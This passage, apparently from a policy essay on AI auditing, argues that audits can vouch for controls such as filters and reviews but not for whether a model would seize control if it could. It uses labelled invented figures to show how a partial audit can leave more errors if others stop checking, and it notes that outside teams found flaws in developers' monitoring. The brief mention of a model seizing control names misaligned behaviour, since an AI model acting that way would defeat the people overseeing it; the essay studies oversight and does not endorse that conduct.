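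The objection is strong for claims about what a model would do if it had the chance to seize control. It is much weaker for claims about whether a filter ran on every route or whether anyone reviewed doubtful identity matches. The false comfort comes from giving a single verdict on both kinds of claim. An auditor could instead give reasonable assurance about the controls and decline to give any about what the model would do.

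Even an honest partial audit can do harm if it leads other people to stop checking. In the example above, 50 claims still contain errors and the auditor finds 30% of them. Suppose, again using invented figures, that regulators, customers and journalists would find 40% on their own, and that the two kinds of check work independently.

| Who checks | Errors that remain |
|---|---|
| Regulators, customers and journalists, without an audit | 30 |
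| The same people, with an audit as well | 21 |
| Only the auditor, because the others relax | 35 |

The audit removes nearly a third of the remaining errors if everyone else keeps checking, but if they stop, more errors remain than if there had been no audit.

So far, the evidence favours partial checks. Anthropic corrected its risk reports after METR criticized them, and small outside teams found weaknesses in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring within weeks. The companies might have found some of these faults themselves, but had not done so before the outside reviews. Auditors also need practice at the lower levels before they can work at the higher ones.

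A useful partial audit could still do harm if lawmakers rewarded every audit equally. California now lets some audits count towards reducing a developer's liability for harm. If three weeks of tests on one product reduced the water developer's liability as much as a year of access to the whole company, the developer would have good reason to buy the cheaper audit. After an attack, people who had lost their water might then find it harder to get compensation because of an audit that never examined the route the criminals used.
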